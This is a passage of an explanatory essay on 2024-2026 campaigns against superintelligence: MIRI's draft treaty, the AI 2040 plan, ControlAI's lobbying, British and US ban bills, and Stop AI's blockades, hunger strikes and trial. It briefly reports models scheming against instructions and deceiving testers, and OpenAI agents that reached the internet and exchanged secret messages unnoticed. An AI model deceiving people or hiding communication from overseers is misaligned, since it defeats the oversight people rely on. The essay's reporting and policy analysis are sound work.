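The draft also rests on an assumption from August 2025 that existing models were not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and mostly let people run the models they had. The draft warned that a delay would change this, and the assumption is now harder to defend. By November 2026 METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution. If that is roughly right, a treaty signed now would also have to control what people ask existing models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

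### Policing research

Many scientists would find the research restrictions the hardest part to accept. The draft treaty would have each country keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The number of people affected would depend on how widely governments monitored the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

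The authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. They argue that AI abilities come from both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one leaves the other free to grow. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and they propose rewards as well as punishments. From 1994 an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and AI researchers who lost their jobs could get similar help.

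Their legal precedents are less reassuring. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The United States also controlled cryptography as a weapon until 1996. That year a federal judge in California ruled that computer source code is protected speech, and strong encryption is now standard in phones. AI algorithms are far more like cryptography than like bomb-making, because millions of people can work on them with ordinary equipment.

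It is also hard to specify which research to ban. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a ban on clever algorithms would miss much of the progress, since a company can improve its data by choosing and cleaning documents more carefully. The drafters do include data selection among the methods that need approval, but only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

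Alignment research has the same problem. Under this agreement, officials might well have prohibited reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it also made models far more useful. The restrictions could block some of the research needed to lift them, unless officials were unusually good at predicting what a safety method would lead to. The draft permits exceptions for safety evaluations, which are different from inventing new training methods.

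### War, and who decides

Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for air strikes included no procedure. The draft includes one, but either of the two most powerful members could block it. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, a finding that it had broken the agreement, or a finding that it had bombed someone without good reason.

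The drafters rely on each country's spies to fill this gap, and would require the technical body to share all its information with both governments. That may be enough for large data centres, but probably not for a small secret laboratory. A government that suspected one would have few options besides complaining or attacking. The drafters also ask members not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power is unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles hit its territory.

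Their examples of force include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Iraq also shows the risk of acting on "credible evidence", because the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. A data centre reveals less about its purpose than a uranium plant does, so mistakes would be at least as likely.

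Scher and colleagues reply that countries will defend themselves against a mortal threat whatever a treaty says. Clear rules, they argue, let everyone know in advance what will provoke an attack and make it harder to use superintelligence as an excuse for some other war. They considered requiring countries to destroy their AI chips, which would give the world years of warning because any country that cheated would first have to rebuild the chip industry. They decided against it because people benefit so much from existing AI. Keeping the chips makes the treaty easier to sign, but a government that seized the data centres in its country could exceed the training limit within hours, although building a superintelligence would presumably take longer.

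### The danger of abuse

A government with a register of every large computer and a list of AI researchers could use both against its critics. The Council could also amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations. If the United States and China agreed, they could authorise large training runs for themselves while prohibiting them for everyone else. An equal veto for China is probably one condition of its membership, since the state that is behind in a race has more reason to break a moratorium. But India or France might see little reason to give up its chips to such an arrangement.

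The drafters admit that their plan could help an authoritarian government, and suggest narrow powers, shared control and openness as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

This is a good answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but an odd one for MIRI to give, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with current methods would obey nobody. In their view the choice is between a risk of tyranny and near-certain extinction, which makes almost any surveillance acceptable. Safeguards therefore matter a great deal, because people who believe they are preventing extinction will find it hard to accept limits on their own power. The draft leaves most of those limits for later negotiation.

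### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which had published the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a shorter delay. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning behind the plan is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

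In *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world then stops training new models but keeps running existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule that frontier companies must publish their algorithms. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that this openness would, roughly, let anyone see whatever an AI company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. If one country disliked another's research, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

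The argument against a longer halt is that somebody will eventually cheat. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that a secret project succeeds or the agreement collapses. The chance of failure is then 26% over ten years and 60% over thirty. If alignment takes ten years, the other twenty add only risk. If it takes thirty, the ten-year plan would end too soon, and governments would have to extend it or go ahead with a technology they could not control. Scher and colleagues accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so they want governments to prepare for a long halt in case it is needed.

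Some people hope that AI will do the alignment research, which would favour the shorter plan. MIRI's drafters doubt it, because the first AIs able to help might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be dangerous to use before anyone had solved it.

MIRI's plan would stop people from publishing better algorithms, while the AI Futures Project's plan would require them to publish. Publication would remove a company's reward for racing, since its rivals would get each discovery at once, but a secret project would get the discoveries too. Publication would greatly help groups that refuse to build AI, because they could check a developer's claims themselves without depending on what Anthropic allows METR to publish.

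Plan A is vaguer than MIRI's draft about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's transparency but objects that it has no decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how governments would see what every chip was doing, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what to allow. MIRI's draft settles this by giving each of two governments a veto, which creates problems of its own.

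Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy might still double in size every year during a slowdown. That forecast assumes that AI is about to become extraordinarily powerful, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would be lost under the plan if it isn't. Under Plan A, companies would go through a great deal of inspection and wait some years before they went back to training larger models. The loss would be greater under MIRI's limits, which fall below models that people were already using in 2024. A world that had overestimated the danger would have to go without better models until experts agreed that it was safe to continue.

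## 2024 to 2026: lobbying for a ban in parliaments and Congress

A draft treaty needs government support to take effect, but in 2024 few legislators had heard of superintelligence, so ControlAI set out to tell them about it. The group began in 2023 as an offshoot of Leahy's company, Conjecture, and first got attention through advertising, including a blimp flown over that year's AI summit, according to Transformer. It started briefing British politicians in late 2024. By September 2026, a British MP had presented a bill to ban superintelligence, and two members of the US Congress had unveiled another.

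### How ControlAI persuades a lawmaker

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. Campaigners first write policies that would prevent superintelligence. They then explain these policies to everyone involved in making laws, including ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each person to take a public position. The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on abilities that might lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Developers of advanced AI would need a licence and, before running a system, would have to show that it will not use a forbidden ability. National laws would come first and a treaty later.

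ControlAI thinks other groups solve part of the problem and hope that somebody else will do the rest. *Designing the DIP* gives the example of METR, which might find that a model is dangerous but could not stop the company from ignoring the finding. That is true, but ControlAI depends on others too, because nobody could enforce its bans without tests like METR's.

Most meetings start with an email to a politician who has never heard of the group. Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. At first García Martínez looked for those already interested in AI, but this was slow. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that writing to everyone worked better than expected. Politicians who don't reply get polite reminders until they do. Many MPs were glad of a free 45-minute explanation,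 because an MP's three to five staff mostly deal with constituents' problems.

The advisers, usually two of them, open by showing the politician the 2023 extinction statement. They point out Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies among the signatories, and let the politician read the names. If they opened by claiming that AI could kill everyone, the politician would ask how, and a lobbyist has little authority on the subject. Then they explain that developers grow AI models rather than write them line by line, and describe experiments in which models schemed against their instructions. They also point out that engineers have to show that a bridge is safe before anyone drives over it. They bring polls and newspaper articles, which the politicians often ask to keep. At the end they ask for a signature and for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

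Most of the politicians had used ChatGPT only for small tasks or not at all. One staff member thought it was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. A briefing can correct mistakes like these fairly easily, but it relies heavily on famous names. A politician who signs because of one list of experts may waver when a minister presents another.

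Letters from the public support the briefings. ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for writing to their representatives. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, credits these emails alone with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Letters therefore look like a poor substitute for meetings, although they may have led some politicians to accept one. People in the United States have used ControlAI's tools to send over 195,000 messages.

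### What a signature is worth

By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and counted over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters. The success rate depends on whom one includes:

| Group | Supporters | Lawmakers met | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | 155 | 400 | 39% |
| Britain, including people who signed without a meeting | 125 | 150 | 83% |
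| Canada | 30 | 100 | 30% |

The figure for all four countries is too low as a measure of persuasion, because it includes Americans and Germans, among whom ControlAI lists no supporters. The British figure is too high, because some people signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza reports that 48.5% of people who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed, up from about one in three in the first few months. The rate is believable, although the authors belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and took their numbers from ControlAI. At that rate, 160 meetings with one new person each would produce about 78 signatures, so almost 50 of the 125 probably came some other way.

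Signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* doesn't commit a politician to vote for anything, and its wording is milder than the group's aims. The first sentence only reports that scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories then assert that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician who wanted companies to publish safety reports but opposed any ban could sign it in good faith.

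An amendment from March 2026, which ControlAI helped to write, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs sponsored it. About 46 MPs had signed the campaign statement by May, so at most about a quarter of the signatories had gone further and sponsored the amendment.

ControlAI has recruited quickly compared with other British campaigns. It gained 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months with about three people working on it. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to gain 246, on an issue that Parliament already accepted. The most successful campaign in lgonza's comparison is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which got Britain's Climate Change Act passed within three and a half years. It had the support of 412 MPs, more than a hundred allied organisations and about 200,000 people who wrote letters,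 far more than ControlAI has so far.

The group also spends most of its time with politicians who don't run the government, although in a parliamentary system ministers decide which bills get enough time to pass. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one.

### The British bill

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker praised the philosopher Mary Warnock for settling a moral question before the technology arrived (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when, the speaker said, nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. This is a good precedent for banning something that does not exist. But the limit worked partly because days are easy to count, and superintelligence has no equally clear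 limit.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. The term covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. As with MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could test for that safely, so in practice the bill depends on rules about "precursors". These include four skills that an AI might exercise without meaningful human direction:

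- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- acquiring enough money to buy what it needs
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons

If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume that the work created a substantial risk of superintelligence. The developer would be guilty if it had also ignored that risk when a reasonable person would not have. Automating AI research would be an offence in itself.

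This last rule would matter immediately, because METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution to research, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could hardly keep up without doing something similar. But the offence applies only when an AI shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each major stage, so a company could try to comply by paying somebody to approve each stage, whether or not that person understood it.

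Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was larger. The court would normally order the model destroyed.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. ControlAI may deserve some credit for that, but companies and the government's own AI Security Institute had just disclosed several cases of models behaving dangerously, which would have worried ministers anyway.

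### Asking for a ban or for modest rules

ControlAI accuses Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work, of being secretive and undemocratic. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mostly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to ControlAI, the funder expected someone to build superintelligence soon and tried to put responsible people in charge. It made a grant to OpenAI in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. In Washington, the funder gave over $80 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that placed several fellows in the Commerce Department under President Biden. The funder also helped found an institute that pays for advisers in congressional offices.

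ControlAI complains that nobody told the public about the danger or asked them what to do about it. It also says that many insiders have discussed extinction among themselves while giving outsiders a milder version. For example, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano helped write a well-known 2016 paper on AI accidents that never mentions extinction, although both have discussed it at length elsewhere.

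The charge of secrecy is overstated, since Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants. There is also a serious case for seeking less than a ban. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he would pause AI worldwide if he could, but that he was unsure about a partial pause, which careless developers could ignore. He preferred to have companies promise in advance to stop if tests found specific dangerous abilities, because people who disagreed about the risk could still agree to that. Modest rules have also become law, whereas no country has banned superintelligence. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A failed bill may also make politicians less willing to try again.

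ControlAI replies that such laws would let a company report its plans properly and then build superintelligence. This is correct, and companies' promises to pause have a poor record. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in its case for a ban, quotes past statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Sanders complains that none has done much to follow through. Karnofsky's family connection to Anthropic also gives outsiders a reason to discount his preference for rules that a frontier developer can accept.

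The two sides are closer than ControlAI suggests. Its British statement also asks for regulation rather than a ban, probably because more politicians will sign it. But ControlAI is open about its final goal. That openness is good, though it would be better if the group did not list its 125 supporters on a page that calls for prohibition, where readers could easily assume that all of them want one. Enforcing a ban would also require the information that modest laws produce. The two approaches conflict mostly when they compete for money or politicians' attention.

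### Who pays

Groups that want a ban or a pause have very unequal resources, and some have much less money than the groups fighting over ordinary AI regulation.

| Organisation | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause | $600,000 in total since 2023 |
| MIRI | A worldwide halt | About $8 million planned for 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public wants it | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 |
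| Public First Action | Transparency rules and limits on chip exports | Nearly $50 million raised |
| Leading the Future | Little regulation of AI companies | More than $100 million |

The Future of Life Institute's fortune came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn backs ControlAI, according to Geo News' *AI regulations gain support from over 100 UK parliamentarians*. He also pays for much of MIRI's work. Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, also gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants to shut down frontier AI development.

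Tallinn, who like Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, defends investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, and that the investments make him richest if AI advances quickly, which is when his donations are most needed. He accepts as fair the objection that other investors reason the same way, so refusing might matter if they all did it. His policy is a reasonable hedge for a donor, but it is less comfortable for campaigners, whose funding may depend on the success of companies they want to stop.

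### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His office cited a series of incidents. In one, in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

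The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on an international ban.

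| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state |
| Warning signs | Helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, modifying itself | Hacking, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology, automating AI research |
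| Other advanced AI | Paused until there are federal rules | Allowed, with precautions |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Punishment for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

A corporate death penalty usually means the state dissolves the company. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

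The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the department made rules, which could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, took two and a half years to issue its main mortgage rules. A president who disliked regulation could not end the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, but could appoint someone to make very weak rules.

### Whether the bill would ban today's models

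The "match or exceed" part of the sponsors' definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It does not specify which people the AI has to match, or how many tasks make a broad range. Whether it covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on the day Sanders announced the bill, may depend on which people and how many tasks are used for the comparison.

| Possible test | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
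|---|---|
| Matches a typical adult on a broad range of office and school work | Almost certainly |
| Exceeds a typical adult on that work | Very probably |
| Matches a typical adult on nearly every mental task, including learning over months | Doubtful |
| Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Nobody has shown that it could |

On the most natural reading, a broad range doesn't mean every task, so the ban would cover Astra and its main competitors. The department would then have to supervise the destruction of products that a great many people use. The sponsors probably don't intend this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

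News reports from 23 September suggest a narrower definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", without the word "match". A narrower definition would help a little, but as the table shows, today's frontier models also exceed most people at a great deal of mental work, so they have largely passed a standard based on a typical adult.

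The ban on models that show warning signs might also cover existing models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each added safeguards to a model because they could not rule out that it would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Models have also deceived people during tests, and if a single case of deception counts as a warning sign, the ban would cover every frontier model.

A vague definition is a practical problem because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and they would look hard at one that carries twenty years in prison. The sponsors could fix this by having the department turn the definition into measurable limits, such as a level of training compute or a score on specified tests, before anyone could go to prison. The department would have to keep revising these limits as AI methods improved. The other half of the definition,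 about disempowering humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it needs measurable limits too.

### Supporters and opponents

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, expected an existential catastrophe on the present course and welcomed a ban. These endorsements make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand AI, though they don't show what most employees of these companies think.

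Not every group that worries about superintelligence agreed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had called earlier that month for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That is a fair objection if China would use the time to catch up. The bill tries to address this with export restrictions and a push for treaties, but the pause would not wait for a treaty.

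The most important opponent was President Trump. He told the United Nations that week that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he is unlikely to sign a ban on it.

ControlAI and Sanders also disagree about data centres. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building them. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes the moratorium as a way to buy time for federal safeguards. ControlAI doesn't support such moratoriums because they don't deal with the risk of extinction. It calls itself strictly non-partisan, and it will need Republican votes that a bill from two leading progressives may not attract.

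Members of Congress also proposed milder measures. Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had drafted a longer bill under which frontier developers would write safety frameworks and independent organisations could verify them.

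### The November midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. This removes one obstacle to the Sanders–Casar bill, which Republican leaders could have kept from reaching a vote. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to hold hearings and order AI companies to hand over documents. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

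The bill will expire with the old Congress in early January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. It would then usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump's signature. To override a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. No plausible number of progressives could supply that many votes, and many Democrats prefer milder rules.

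Voters did not clearly ask for a ban either. Candidates in both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and pro-safety groups well, and concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

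The largest of those pro-safety groups are not anti-AGI organisations. Public First Action, which two former congressmen founded in 2025, wants AI companies to disclose more, supports limits on chip exports, and opposes a federal law that would override state rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. By October it had spent about $24 million on the elections, more than half of it in support of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI safety. A company trying to build AGI can fund these policies because none of them would stop it from doing so.

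These elections therefore helped transparency rules more than they helped a ban. Sanders and Casar still kept pressing for their bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), published on 1 December, reports them arguing against a proposal from Amodei, who by then wanted Congress to slow down advanced AI without banning it.

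## 2024 to 2026: blockades, hunger strikes and the question of violence

Congress may need years to pass a law against superintelligence, and some people expect AGI sooner. In 2024 two of them, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI to obstruct AI companies directly. Both had been active in PauseAI and wanted it to break the law nonviolently, which its leaders would not allow. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US: "I kicked them out".

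Stop AI soon quarrelled with most people who shared its fears. In February 2025, according to Transformer, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. In April a protester shouted during an event with Bengio, who had signed the pause letter.

### A permanent ban

Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4. It argues that nobody should build an AGI because no experiment could prove that it will never want something that leads to human extinction. The premise is true, but no experiment could prove this about any machine or person either. PauseAI and MIRI would allow development to resume once researchers had solved alignment, but no research could meet Stop AI's standard.

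Its proposed limits are also far stricter. Governments would first ban models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, then lower the limit to 10¹². One H100 chip can do that many operations in about a millisecond. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, took several hundred thousand times as many. Stop AI mistakenly compares its limit to the power of IBM's Watson computer, which is measured in operations per second, while a training limit counts total operations. The group says the lower limit would leave room for specialised AI tools, but it would rule out nearly all of them.

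Stop AI also wants to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let members of a profession vote to keep AI out of their work. When asked whether it wants to ban all AI, the group answers "not necessarily". PauseAI's supporters can fairly say they oppose AGI rather than AI, but that distinction hardly applies to Stop AI.

### The case for breaking the law

Stop AI is hurrying because some experts thought AGI could be a year or two away. The group thinks little harm is done if they are wrong and five years pass without it, but everyone may die if they are right and nobody acts. It adds that criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead". This is a reasonable way to think about a single arrest but a worse way to run an organisation, because if AGI takes ten years, a group that has used up its members' money, health and freedom in the first two can do little after that.

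Stop AI also relies on the 3.5% rule, which in the United States would mean about 12 million active protesters. The rule has the same weaknesses here as it does for PauseAI. Stop AI's second theory is that a far smaller group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. That seems unlikely, since police can clear a doorway in an hour or so, employees can work from home, and training runs continue without anyone in the office.

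Stop AI models itself on Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. It credits the group with winning that demand in 2024 with much less than 1% of the population. However, the Labour Party had promised to stop issuing licences before it won that year's election, and nobody knows how much the roadblocks influenced the promise. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five of Just Stop Oil's activists to four or five years in prison for planning to block the M25, the motorway around London.

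Stop AI plans to win in America first and then help people in China and Russia resist their own governments peacefully. It cites a poll in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on powerful models even if American companies might fall behind China. The poll is useful evidence about American voters, but it gives no reason to expect the Chinese government to stop.

### Chained doors and hunger strikes

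Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco more than once. On Saturday 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cut the chain. Transformer reports three arrests, including Reichstadter's.

On 1 September Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Two other men, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi ended his fast after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after 30, but none of them got a company to stop developing AGI.

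Trazzi had asked for less than a halt. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. The hunger strike may have had nothing to do with his answer, but the answer shows why a narrow demand is useful. A company can meet it without going out of business, and campaigners can then quote the answer to its competitors. In March Trazzi helped organise a lawful protest where people asked Amodei to commit publicly to a pause, and Futurism counted nearly 200 people there.

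Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Elliot Callender, who is 22, wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. According to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026), Callender also asked it to stop training models and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic was never likely to do any of that. But Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The headline demand was for Anthropic to warn that AI might kill everyone, which would have been a much smaller concession. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December.

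Hunger strikes have worked best against governments that would take the blame for a death. A company can more easily wait, particularly when most of its customers have never heard of the striker. The protest can still reach employees, who walk past every day and may already have doubts. They have more influence than people blockading the door because the company needs them. Pi and colleagues' examples include the Google workers whose protests ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

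### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The criminal case over the blockades gave Stop AI more publicity than the blockades had. In early November 2025, Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena to appear at the trial. The stunt made national news. Stop AI hoped that a jury would have to consider the danger of extinction, perhaps for the first time.

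In June 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old member of the group, over the February 2025 blockade. San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* lists four offences:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

Stop AI had publicly defended its blockades as an attempt to slow down a company that was endangering everyone on Earth. This is a necessity defence, which California allows when someone breaks the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm, reasonably believes that the act is necessary, and has no adequate legal alternative. The last condition is very hard for protesters to meet, so even a juror who believed that AI might kill everyone could still vote to convict. The police had offered the protesters a legal place to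 protest a few feet away, and other groups were lobbying against AGI without breaking any laws. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected the defence for people who had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could have petitioned Congress. State courts don't have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning applies equally well to blocking OpenAI's front door.

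The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days. She reported to jail on 14 August, the day after her planned 69th birthday dinner, according to Shugerman (2026), in *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that she had about a week left after credit for time served. She said she was "not the one that should be in jail", and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported her appeal to AI executives to regain their humanity. Reichstadter had also spent time in the county jail, in December 2025, for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, so Kaufmyn was probably the first person to serve a sentence for protesting AI, not the first to be jailed.

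A week in jail was a light sentence, and jailing a protester of retirement age makes a sympathetic news story. The sentence doesn't seem to have discouraged others. That same month, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested at least four people for blocking its doors, but the shares still rose sharply. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identifies Reichstadter as one of those arrested.

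### Sam Kirchner

By then Stop AI had lost both founders. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly hit Matthew Hall, another leader, during an argument over the group's direction. Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he would get a weapon and use it against OpenAI's staff. It expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. On 21 November callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told employees there to stay inside.

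No attack happened. Kirchner, who was 27, disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. The accusations against him come mainly from former colleagues and people who called the police, and he has never answered them in public.

Stop AI's proposal had promised that the group would never turn violent and would condemn anyone who did. The group went further when it reported a founder to the police and to the company it was fighting. Doing so seriously damaged its reputation, and is the best evidence that its leaders meant what they said. The case also shows how little a small protest group can do when a member is in distress. The people around Kirchner were volunteers who believed that everyone might soon die, and some were probably in no state to help.

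### The attacks of 2026

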